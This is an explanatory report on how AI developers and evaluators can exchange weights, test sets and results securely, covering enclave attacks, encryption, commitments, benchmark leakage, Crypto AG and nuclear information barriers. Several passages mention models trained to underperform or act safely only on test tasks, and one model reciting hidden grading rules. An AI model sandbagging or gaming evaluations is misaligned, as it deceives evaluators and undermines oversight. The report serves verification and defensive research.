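Neither AMD nor Intel treats physical attacks as its responsibility. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail, and Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks are out of scope. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel says some newer processors have a mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It also advises anyone relying on an enclave to find out who physically protects the machine.

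That position is reasonable for a company mainly worried about remote hackers, because a reputable cloud host guards its buildings and has little reason to attack its customers. It helps parties that distrust each other much less, since one of them may own the server. The argument that a host would need the chip maker's help to break an enclave no longer holds for these machines.

### Attacks through software

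Some attacks do not require anyone to open the server. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's enclaves that requires control of the host's software, which every cloud company has. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious host could read and change an enclave's memory and forge attestation reports.

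Unlike the physical attacks, Fabricked has a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum firmware version for each affected processor, and a party can refuse to release its key to a machine running anything older. However, the researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and the first server fixes didn't come out until late November. For about three months, an enclave with the latest firmware would have passed every check and still been vulnerable.

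Intel's TDX has had similar security flaws. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported on 11 August 2026 that flaws in TDX could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers. The Gemini tests used this kind of enclave, with Google as the privileged host. An earlier joint review by Microsoft and Intel had found six vulnerabilities in TDX, three of which broke its basic protection of the virtual machine, in some cases by allowing forged attestation data.

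A host may also learn something through a side-channel attack, which observes how an enclave uses its memory without reading the contents. A 2026 attack, TDXRay, let a malicious host infer the prompts that users sent to a language model, which in an evaluation would be the secret test questions. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that programmers can prevent this with careful software inside the enclave. Even if that is true, it adds another requirement to the code review, and few evaluators have staff who could check it.

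### Choosing a host

Since physical access defeats current enclaves, the parties should decide who houses the machine according to whose secrets could be stolen there.

| Who houses the machine | Secrets most at risk | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test set | The questions are replaceable, or the evaluator can inspect and seal the server |
| Evaluator | Weights | The evaluator's building is as secure as the developer's |
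| Cloud company with no stake in the model | Both, from the company's staff | Neither party is a likely target for a foreign intelligence agency |
| Custodian, with guards or seals from both parties | Both, if the guards or seals fail | A leak would be very damaging and the parties can afford the expense |

For a frontier model, the developer's own data centre is usually the least bad choice, because the weights are already there and a leaked test set costs far less to replace than a leaked model. A government with a classified test would reasonably refuse to send it there, and would need a custodian or its own site.

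Wherever the machine is, the parties should accept reports only from processors they have inspected and registered. A forged report would then fail unless it was signed with a key stolen from one of them. Both parties can also watch a few registered servers much more easily than an entire cloud.

They could also repeat a test on enclaves from different chip makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. This makes the result harder to fake but the files easier to steal. Suppose they use two types of enclave, each with an independent 10% chance of being broken. An attacker who wants to fake the result has to break both, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. An attacker who only wants to copy the weights can break either one, so the chance rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Repeating the test on a second type of enclave therefore makes sense when the model is already public and people only doubt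 the score.

### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the parties would not need the enclave. The evaluator encrypts its questions, the developer runs the model on the ciphertext without learning the questions, and the evaluator decrypts the answers.

A simple scheme from 2010 shows how this can work. The evaluator chooses a secret odd number, say 101, and encrypts a bit b as

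c = 101q + 2r + b

where q is a large random number and r is a small one. To decrypt, it divides c by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0.

Suppose the evaluator encrypts the bit 1 twice, as 714 (q = 7, r = 3) and as 409 (q = 4, r = 2). The developer doesn't know 101, but can multiply the two ciphertexts to get 292,026. The evaluator divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1 × 1 = 1. If the developer adds the ciphertexts instead, the remainder is 12, which is even, so the answer is 0, the XOR of the two bits. These two operations are enough to build any calculation.

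The remainders grow with each multiplication, which eventually causes errors. The original ciphertexts had remainders of 7 and 5, and their product has a remainder of 35. If the developer multiplies that product by 409 again, the remainder should be 175, but because 175 is larger than 101, the evaluator gets 74 and wrongly reads a 0. Practical schemes use far larger numbers and periodically process the ciphertext to make the remainder small again, which takes a great deal of computation.

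Language models need very long chains of multiplications. In 2024 the NEXUS system took 37.3 seconds on GPUs to process one short input with a version of BERT with about 110 million parameters. Run normally, the same model takes milliseconds on an ordinary GPU. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need almost four days for each token of its answer. Newer methods and hardware have probably improved on this, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster to compete with an enclave.

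Homomorphic encryption also does not show which model the developer used. A developer that expected a bad result could run a safer model on the encrypted questions, and the evaluator would not know.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer could publish a commitment to its weights and later prove that those weights produced a particular answer.

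A small example of Claus Schnorr's protocol for proving knowledge of a private key can use the same keys as the threshold decryption example. The private key is 5 and the public key is 8⁵ = 14 (mod 103), with exponents reduced modulo 17.

1. The developer picks a random number, say 6, and sends 8⁶ = 9.
2. The evaluator replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The developer sends 6 + 3 × 5 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17.
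4. The evaluator checks that 8⁴ = 79 and that 9 × 14³ = 79 (mod 103).

The random 6 hides the private key, because any key from 0 to 16 could have produced the response 4. Someone without the key could cheat only by guessing the challenge in advance, which works once in 17 attempts here and practically never with full-sized numbers.

Proving a language model's answer requires doing something similar for billions of multiplications. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could do this for a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, producing a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proving 10,000 answers would take about 100 days. Schnabl and colleagues described proofs of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than their own method.

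Zero-knowledge proofs protect the weights but not the test set, because the developer has to see each question to compute the answer and the proof.

| | GPU enclave | Homomorphic encryption | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights from the evaluator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shows which model ran | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relies on | The chip maker and whoever guards the server | Mathematics and correct software | Mathematics and correct software |
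| Published cost | About 5–38% extra time | 37 seconds for one pass of a small model (2024) | Up to 15 minutes per proof for a medium-sized model (2024) |

Despite their weaknesses, enclaves are the only one of these methods practical for a full evaluation of a large model. The methods also work together, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how OpenMined combines several of them in its software.

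For example, the evaluator could run 10,000 questions in an enclave, then pick 20 at random and ask the developer for zero-knowledge proofs of those answers. If someone had used a forged attestation to replace 10% of the answers, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proofs would take about five hours at the 2024 speed. The evaluator would have to reveal the 20 questions, and the developer would have to be able to reproduce its model's answers exactly.

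## How can test sets and results be exchanged without leaks or later denial?

Even a perfect enclave has to output a result, and most evaluations still run without an enclave. The developer and the evaluator can then dispute which questions, model and pass mark they agreed on.

Training on leaked questions usually raises a model's score, but on a test of dangerous skills the developer would prefer a low score. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to underperform, or to behave safely, only on the test tasks. A developer that dislikes a result can also claim that the evaluator tested an old version or used the wrong settings.

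Evaluators can be tempted to cheat too. One that wants attention could swap in harder questions after seeing the model's answers, and one that wants another contract could leave out the worst results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, as well as potential conflicts of interest. Better procedures would also help honest developers because, as Trask and colleagues point out, even a slight chance of a leak undermines a good score.

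### How much leaked questions raise scores

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a check on four public base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then recited other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and in one case reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, counting every recited question as wrong.

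| Base model | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some of the recited questions anyway. It also misses any question that a model had memorised but did not recite.

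Controlled experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote multiple-choice tasks with four options and no clue to the right one. Singh then trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Without the answers, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Training on the answers added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and most of the gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks.

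Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found the opposite about rewording. They trained small models on data containing up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but fell back to almost zero when the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models, with at most 344 million parameters, had memorised long leaked solutions word for word, whereas Singh's had learned short leaked facts that were still correct after rewording. An evaluator therefore can't rely on rewording to make a leaked test usable again.

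In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) found that models deliberately trained on test questions gained about 19 points on the original wording relative to a paraphrase. But when they ranked 47 public models by their scores on paraphrased questions, no model moved more than three places. However, those models date from the Llama 3 generation or earlier, and ERNIE's fall suggests that leakage has since become more uneven across models. Stable rankings are also of little use to a government that wants to know whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold, because that depends on the score itself.

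Scoring rules can also leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a test of AI agents in which Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden grading rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When asked to list its instructions for one music task, the model gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests.

### Committing to a score

A commitment lets a party fix a statement now and reveal it later. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must be hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the statement, and binding, so that the party cannot later open it to a different statement.

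A bare hash is binding, but it often doesn't hide the value. Suppose an evaluator gives a model a whole-number score from 0 to 100 on tasks related to nerve agents, and the score is 1. The evaluator hashes the text "1" with SHA-256, a common hash function, and publishes the result, which begins 6b86b273. The developer hashes "0" and gets a hash beginning 5feceb66, then hashes "1" and finds a match. The developer can find any score this way in at most 101 guesses.

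The evaluator can prevent this by adding a random 256-bit number r to the score s before hashing:

C = H(r ‖ s)

Someone guessing the score would now have to try up to 101 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations. To open the commitment, the evaluator reveals r and s, and the developer checks that they hash to C.

The parties should fix the length of r in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator whose r ended in 7 and whose score was 3 could later move the 7 from r to the score and claim 73, and the hash would still match. The evaluator also needs a new r for each commitment, because once a shared r is revealed, anyone could find the other scores in at most 101 guesses. A test set is far too long to guess, but it still needs its own r. Without one, anyone with a leaked copy could hash it and confirm that it was genuine.

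Anthropic used hashes in this way in April 2026, after finding software flaws that it could not safely describe until the software's owners had fixed them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files could even be empty, so readers cannot check them until the release.

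### Fixing the terms before a test

An evaluator and a developer could use commitments as follows.

1. The evaluator commits to the test set and, separately, to the scoring rule, including the pass mark.
2. The developer commits to the hash of the weights and to the settings, such as the system prompt and any safety filters.
3. Both sign the full list of commitments, and each keeps a copy.
4. They run the test.
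5. The developer opens its commitments to the evaluator, and the evaluator opens the scoring rule. The evaluator opens the test set when it no longer needs to keep the questions secret.

If the evaluator later changed the pass mark from 20 to 10, the developer could show that the new rule did not match the commitment. The developer could not claim it had submitted a different version for testing. If the test runs in an enclave, the enclave can hash the files it loads and check them against the commitments without showing either side the other's secrets.

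The developer must commit to a model before it sees any test questions. In the workflow in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the provider sees the audit data before committing, so it could tune a model to the audit and commit to that one. *TRUST* (2026), a proposal for decentralised testing, uses a better order. The test's sponsor commits to the questions, then developers register the hashes of their models and cannot change them. Both sides also put down a deposit.

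The evaluator can use a Merkle tree to prove that one disputed question was in the test without revealing the other 999. It commits to each question separately, hashes the commitments in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left, which it publishes. To reveal one question, it opens that question's commitment and supplies the ten neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the published one. At 32 bytes each, these hashes add only 320 bytes.

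A party can still make several commitments and open only the one it likes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard let favoured companies withdraw scores and did not guarantee that the listed model was the one available to the public. If 27 equally good variants had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would be about two points too high on average.

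Singh and colleagues recommend banning withdrawals and limiting private variants, for example to three at a time. In a private exchange, the parties could number every commitment and agree to open each one, or explain why they haven't, by a set date. They could also leave the random values and files with a custodian, in case one side refuses to open a commitment after a bad result.

Human or AI graders can commit to their scores too. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) proposes that an AI judge commit to each score before learning which model wrote the answer. In the paper's pilot, one judge gave a model 7 points more on questions about the chip industry's geopolitics when it knew the model's name. The pilot compared 18 judge-model pairs in several categories, so a few differences like this could be due to chance, but blind grading is sensible anyway. The proposed design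 records the commitments on a blockchain, which seems unnecessary for two parties who can each keep a signed copy.

### Signed and dated results

After the test, the evaluator should sign a record that contains the score, the settings, the number of runs and all the commitments. Without the commitments, someone could attach a genuine signed score to another model. The developer should sign the same record to acknowledge that it received the result. The record should have a separate space for objections, so that a developer doesn't refuse to sign because it disagrees.

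Someone other than the signer needs to confirm the date, because a signer can set its own clock to any time. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the signer sends the record's hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never sees the record. The timestamp proves that the record existed by then, although it might be older.

An enclave can produce much of this automatically, as in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for AI reviews of grant applications in which the signed record also includes an RFC 3161 timestamp and hashes of the model's full input and output.

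A valid signature doesn't show that the questions were good, that the grading was correct or that the evaluator reported every run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is a small example of an honest mistake. Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73% after a better check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. A signature on the first figure would still have been valid. A signed correction should include the hash of the record it replaces, so that readers can find both.

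Signed results, like signed weights, also do not show that customers are using the tested model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported results as giving very little confidence on their own, and estimated in June 2025 that enclaves would take one to four years to become a practical way of checking this.

### How much a result gives away

A result always reveals something about the secret files. If it can take N values, it reveals at most log₂ N bits of information. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so it reveals at most about 6.7 bits. A list of 1,000 pass or fail marks has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values and can reveal up to 1,000 bits. The marks usually reveal less, because some are predictable. If a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each question, the list contains about 469 bits on average.

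The limit holds even if one party has hidden malicious code in the test program. Such code could disguise part of the weights as a score, but at 6.7 bits per run it could leak only a tiny fraction of them. To keep the limit this low, the parties have to fix the output format, because a score with ten decimal places could carry about 40 bits and a one-megabyte report could carry 8 million.

Bits measure the amount of information, not its importance. A yes-or-no answer on whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is a single bit, but it may be the most sensitive fact in the report.

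Repeated scores add up. Suppose a developer can submit answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions as often as it likes. It submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses each set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote on every question. Each set is then right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. For k submissions and n questions, with k much smaller than n, the expected accuracy is roughly

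½ + 0.32 √(k/n)

or about 60% in this case, although nobody has read a single question. Recovering all the answers from whole-number scores would take at least 150 submissions, since the answers contain 1,000 bits. If the evaluator allows only five runs, the scores can reveal at most about 33 bits.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes the strictest limit, under which each model takes each test once and the test is later retired and published. This suits ordinary tests if people keep writing new questions, but an evaluator shouldn't publish a retired test about making weapons.

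A developer given only a total score, such as 98%, can't tell which answers to fix. The parties can release the details in stages.

| When | What the developer receives | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| After the run | One score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits |
| After the developer has responded to the score | Ten category scores from 0 to 100 | 67 bits |
| When the test retires | Questions, marks and transcripts | Everything |

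Each category needs a reasonable number of questions, since the score for a category with only one question is that question's mark. The evaluator should make an exception for dangerous failures, such as a working attack, because the developer needs those transcripts immediately. The evaluator can replace the few questions the transcripts reveal.

### One report for several readers

A developer, a government institute and the public may each be entitled to different parts of the same report. The evaluator can split the report into parts, encrypt each part with its own data key, and wrap for each recipient only the keys that recipient may use. If it wrote three versions instead, nobody could easily tell whether they agreed.

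| Part of the report | Developer | Government institute | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Category scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transcripts of dangerous answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Secret questions and grading notes | No | Yes | No |
| Classified analysis | No | Yes | No |

With ML-KEM-1024, the extra data is trivial. Each recipient needs one 1,568-byte ciphertext to establish a wrapping key, plus 40 bytes for every data key wrapped with it. Classified material would normally have to stay on a separate network, so the institute would add that material itself.

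The evaluator should sign a list of commitments, one for each part, and put the random value for each commitment inside the matching encrypted part. Recipients who can open the same part can then check that they are reading the same text. Everyone can also see from the list that other parts exist. British and American intelligence agencies planned something similar in 1956, when they proposed to give notice whenever they withheld a method.

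### Findings the developer may not see

Sometimes a government finds a problem but cannot legally tell the developer exactly what it is. In one such case that Anthropic has described, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for conversations about nuclear weapons, at a classification level the company was allowed to read.

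Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations. To check it without showing the government its users' data, the company generated hundreds of artificial conversations. The NNSA confirmed that the results matched the expected labels. In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East, but a later review step corrected these errors.

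So a developer can fix a problem without knowing all the secrets behind it. But Anthropic could not judge whether the NNSA had left anything important off the list. A developer could ask for one of its own cleared employees, or a cleared reviewer both sides accept, to read the full findings and sign a statement that the summary is fair. The agency could also commit to the full report, for example by releasing a hash of it, so that it could not rewrite the findings in a later dispute, though it would probably need permission to release even a hash of a classified document.

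### What is public about current practice

Companies publish a fair amount about their results but much less about how they exchange them. Anthropic issues a system card with each model and plans a wider risk report every three to six months. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest scores, partly because those scores depend on Anthropic's internal test software.

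The UK's AI Security Institute publishes some results for named models. In an assessment reproduced by OODAloop, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when given access and told to do so.

The US testing framework is far more secretive. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or reveal who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

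The public therefore can't tell whether the framework uses commitments or signed results, who can decrypt a report, or what happens when a developer disputes one. Anthropic's account of its work with the NNSA also leaves out how the two sides encrypted what they exchanged and who held the keys. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a list of failed safeguards would help attackers. But a government could publish its rules for committing to tests, signing results and handling disputes without revealing any questions or scores. Developers would then know, before submitting a model, how either side could prove what had happened.

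## Whose hardware can rival parties trust?

A commitment, a signature or an encrypted file is only as reliable as the device that produces it. Whoever builds the device can make it generate weak keys, copy the files it handles or sign false statements. Two parties can therefore lose their secrets to the manufacturer even if they agree on a sound algorithm and keep separate keys.

A buyer can check a hardware security module's AES encryption by comparing its output with the result from another company's computer, because AES has one correct output for each key and input. The buyer can't check the module's random numbers this way, because they have no correct value. A rigged module could generate every 256-bit key from one of only 2⁴⁰ starting values, and the keys would pass the usual tests of randomness. A manufacturer that tried a billion starting values per second would find the right one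 within about 18 minutes.

### The Crypto AG case

For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold governments cipher machines that its secret owners knew how to break. The owners were the CIA and, until 1993, West Germany's intelligence service, the BND. Miller (2020) reported this in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*, using internal histories from both agencies that the newspaper and the German broadcaster ZDF had obtained.

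Crypto AG's arrangement with the United States began in 1951 with a handshake between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and the American codebreaker William Friedman. Hagelin agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. In return, the Americans would pay him up to $700,000 for lost sales.

In the 1960s Crypto needed help moving from gears to electronic circuits, and the NSA began designing the weaknesses itself. One of its analysts had realised that a circuit could seem to produce an endless random stream while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. The Combined Cipher Machine had a similar fault by accident in 1943. The NSA designed the inner workings of Crypto's H-460, released in 1967. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for the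 rest. The rigging sometimes cut codebreaking from months to seconds. Choosing their own keys didn't protect customers, because the flaw was in how the machine used the key.

The CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in 1970 for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the sale behind shell companies and shares that named no owner, and only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's role. More than 120 countries used the company's machines. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from these machines, and American analysts could read 80–90% of Iran's traffic. The Soviet Union and China never bought them because they suspected the company had Western ties.

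Crypto's own engineers were harder to fool. In 1977 the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. Frutiger had apparently fixed the machines in Damascus. Two other engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of ciphertext with the original text. Caflisch also designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared messages encrypted with it would be unreadable. The company built it into 50 machines before managers noticed, and sold those machines to banks. The two agencies recruited a Swedish mathematician to design subtler flaws, which had to pass the usual statistical tests and look like mistakes if anyone found them.

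The secret came out slowly. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan made clear in a speech that the United States had read Libya's messages, and Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Buehler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the arrangement. Buehler took his suspicions to the Swiss press, and Swiss television and the Baltimore Sun reported parts of the story in 1994 and 1995. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost at once. The BND sold its share to the CIA, which continued the operation until 2018. The full account appeared in February 2020.

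*Fall Crypto AG* (GPDel, 2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, confirmed that foreign intelligence services had owned Crypto AG and that the company had exported weak encryption machines. Swiss foreign intelligence had known this since the autumn of 1993. It kept the secret from ministers, told the federal police that it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company, and used what it knew to decrypt other countries' messages.

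The Swiss government's Crypto machines were secure, but another Swiss company sold the government insecure ones. Swiss specialists found and fixed weaknesses in several types of device. GPDel concluded that the government could be sure of its encryption only if it bought from Swiss companies. That makes sense for a country protecting its own secrets, but a device shared by two rival countries cannot come from a domestic supplier for both.

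### Ways to depend less on one maker

| Approach | What it makes harder | Deception still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral manufacturer | Open favouritism towards one party | One party secretly owns or infiltrates the maker |
| Random selection for inspection | Rigging a few devices in a batch | A flaw that inspectors do not recognise, or a swap after the selection |
| Joint design and construction | Hidden features in the plans | Altered parts, or tampering by whoever stores the finished device |
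| Two makers' devices in series | Reading a file by rigging one device | One owner behind both makers, or the same faulty part in both devices |
| Open design | Hidden weaknesses in the plans | A finished chip that differs from the plans |

The Crypto AG case is a strong argument against relying on neutrality alone. GPDel points out that Switzerland's neutral image makes its companies attractive cover for foreign spies. Checking who owns the maker may not help either, since the Swiss federal police investigated Crypto in 1994 and 1995 without establishing who owned it. A neutral maker is a smaller risk if the device is very simple. The hotline's Norwegian machines only combined two tapes, which left much less room to hide a flaw than in a machine that generated its own random-looking stream.

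With random selection, the maker might deliver 20 identical devices. The other party picks one to use and takes the other 19 apart. A maker that rigged only one device would have a 1-in-20 chance of getting it into service, and otherwise inspectors would open it. Rigging all 20 would guarantee a rigged device in service but give the inspectors 19 chances to spot the flaw. They might still mistake a well-designed flaw for an honest error, as Crypto's owners intended. A government can afford to take apart 19 security modules, but servers with eight AI chips cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each.

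Two devices in series work much like two layered national ciphers. The sender and the recipient should each put their own device next to the unencrypted file, so that the outer device handles only ciphertext. This protects the file only if the devices' makers are independent. Miller reports that the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and supported a third, so a government that combined two companies' machines could have bought both from companies the CIA owned or supported. Rivals who each bring a device from their own industry would avoid this risk. The method works only for encrypting files, though, because a machine that runs a model has to decrypt the weights.

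Anyone can look for weaknesses in an open design, but checking that a chip matches its design is much harder, since an advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and a thorough examination usually destroys it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain dominated by Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacturing, and ASML and a few others for factory equipment, mostly in countries allied with the United States. China would have little reason to consider any of them neutral. Rivals would probably do better to put the security functions in a small, simple chip that an older factory in either country could make.

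### Yes or no, without the measurement

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for years. To confirm that a sealed container holds part of a warhead, they need to measure its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal secrets about the weapon. An information barrier takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and shows the inspectors only a yes or no.

The host fears that the box will record its secrets, while the inspectors fear that it will show a green light regardless of what is in the container. Both want to examine the box before use, but whoever handles it last could alter it.

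They also have to fix the criterion in advance. If the inspectors could choose a new threshold for every reading, seven answers would narrow a hidden value to less than 1% of its original range, because 2⁷ is 128.

Britain and Norway started building an information barrier together in 2007, the first collaboration on this kind of research between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes two prototypes of a joint design, one built in each country. A detector recorded gamma rays, and an electronic unit checked whether their energies matched the declared material. The unit then showed a green or red light and deleted the data. The designers used ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Inspectors could ask the host to swap any module before use and then examine the one removed. After use, they could examine every module except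 the one that had processed the secret data.

The two countries tried the prototypes in June 2009 in a mock dismantlement of a bomb. They swapped roles, so that Norway played the nuclear power. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Both prototypes worked. But the host supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. Nobody checked whether the host's equipment was genuine.

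A second exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went less smoothly. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the host would not provide plans of the building or explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could neither judge whether the seals and detector would work nor rule out the host faking a reading. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that both sides need to protect the equipment while installing, using and retrieving it.

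A later version of the technology checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold, without showing the ratio. The team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and an improved analysis method on standard samples in 2014. By 2015 the technology could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but the team was still working out how to interpret a reading from an unknown object in the field.

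Trust in the equipment remained the harder problem. Hoibraten (2011) says that an information barrier is only as good as the trust the parties place in it. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, which describes a research project led by King's College London, calls complete confidence impossible or at best very challenging, because the host has to keep some information secret. Chambers (2020) still listed trusting the equipment among the British programme's key challenges.

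A secure enclave that reports only whether a model passed a test is an information barrier for AI. The parties could check the enclave by running the secret model in random order among public models whose results they already know, including some that should fail. This would quickly expose an enclave that passed everything, but not one rigged to recognise a hidden marker in the secret file. The parties would also need to tie the file to an earlier commitment, because a weight file has no equivalent of plutonium's characteristic radiation to show that it is the real one.

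### Guarantees built into AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA, proposes building such a barrier into AI hardware. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything going in and out. The processor could sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the details, and could optionally block work that broke agreed rules. The design would be open source, and the enclosure would have to resist attacks by governments.

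O'Gara and colleagues examine a wider set of chip-based checks, drawing on an August 2024 workshop. The table lists the main ideas from both reports, with the most obvious way to defeat each.

| What the parties want to show | What the hardware would do | Obvious way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training stayed below a computing limit | Count operations on each chip and sign the total | Train on chips without the hardware |
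| A chip is in an agreed region | Sign quick replies to trusted servers nearby | Answer from elsewhere with a stolen key |
| A cluster is no larger than agreed | Encrypt the links and refuse extra chips | Link several clusters over an ordinary network |
| A model lacks a dangerous skill | Run an agreed test and sign only the result | Train the model to underperform |
| Weights run only on approved chips | Encrypt the weights for those chips before they leave | Break open one approved chip |

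The location check relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that returns a signed reply within four milliseconds can be at most 600 kilometres away. The last check in the table would be the most useful for exchanging weights, because the recipient could run the model without holding a key that decrypts it.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. This might suit a government that exports chips, but a rival would be foolish to depend on chips that another government could switch off.

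All these checks depend on a private signing key inside each device. In the flexible design, the key stays in the enclosure, and a tamper detector erases it if anyone tries to break in. The detector could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. All parties would monitor the supply chain for the guarantee processors and the enclosures.

The parties also have to decide where the key is made. A factory that creates the key could keep a copy, and a chip that creates its own could use a rigged random-number generator. One solution is to make the key from numbers supplied by the chip and both governments, much as in distributed key generation. With the small numbers from the earlier examples, it would work like this:

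1. The chip picks a secret number, say 6, and publishes 8⁶ = 9 (mod 103).
2. The two governments pick 4 and 3. They publish 8⁴ = 79 and 8³ = 100, and each privately enters its own number into the chip.
3. The chip adds the three numbers to get its private key, 13. Anyone can work out that its public key must be 9 × 79 × 100 = 30 (mod 103).

A chip maker that predicted the 6 and worked for one government would still not know the other government's number. But a rigged chip could leak the key later by hiding parts of it in the random numbers that many signature methods use. A real system would also need a quantum-resistant equivalent.

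A party could also compromise the chips through software updates. Under the flexible design, chips could stop working unless their owners regularly installed new firmware, for example every three months. A party that could sign this firmware on its own could weaken every chip at once, so rivals would need to divide the signing key between them.

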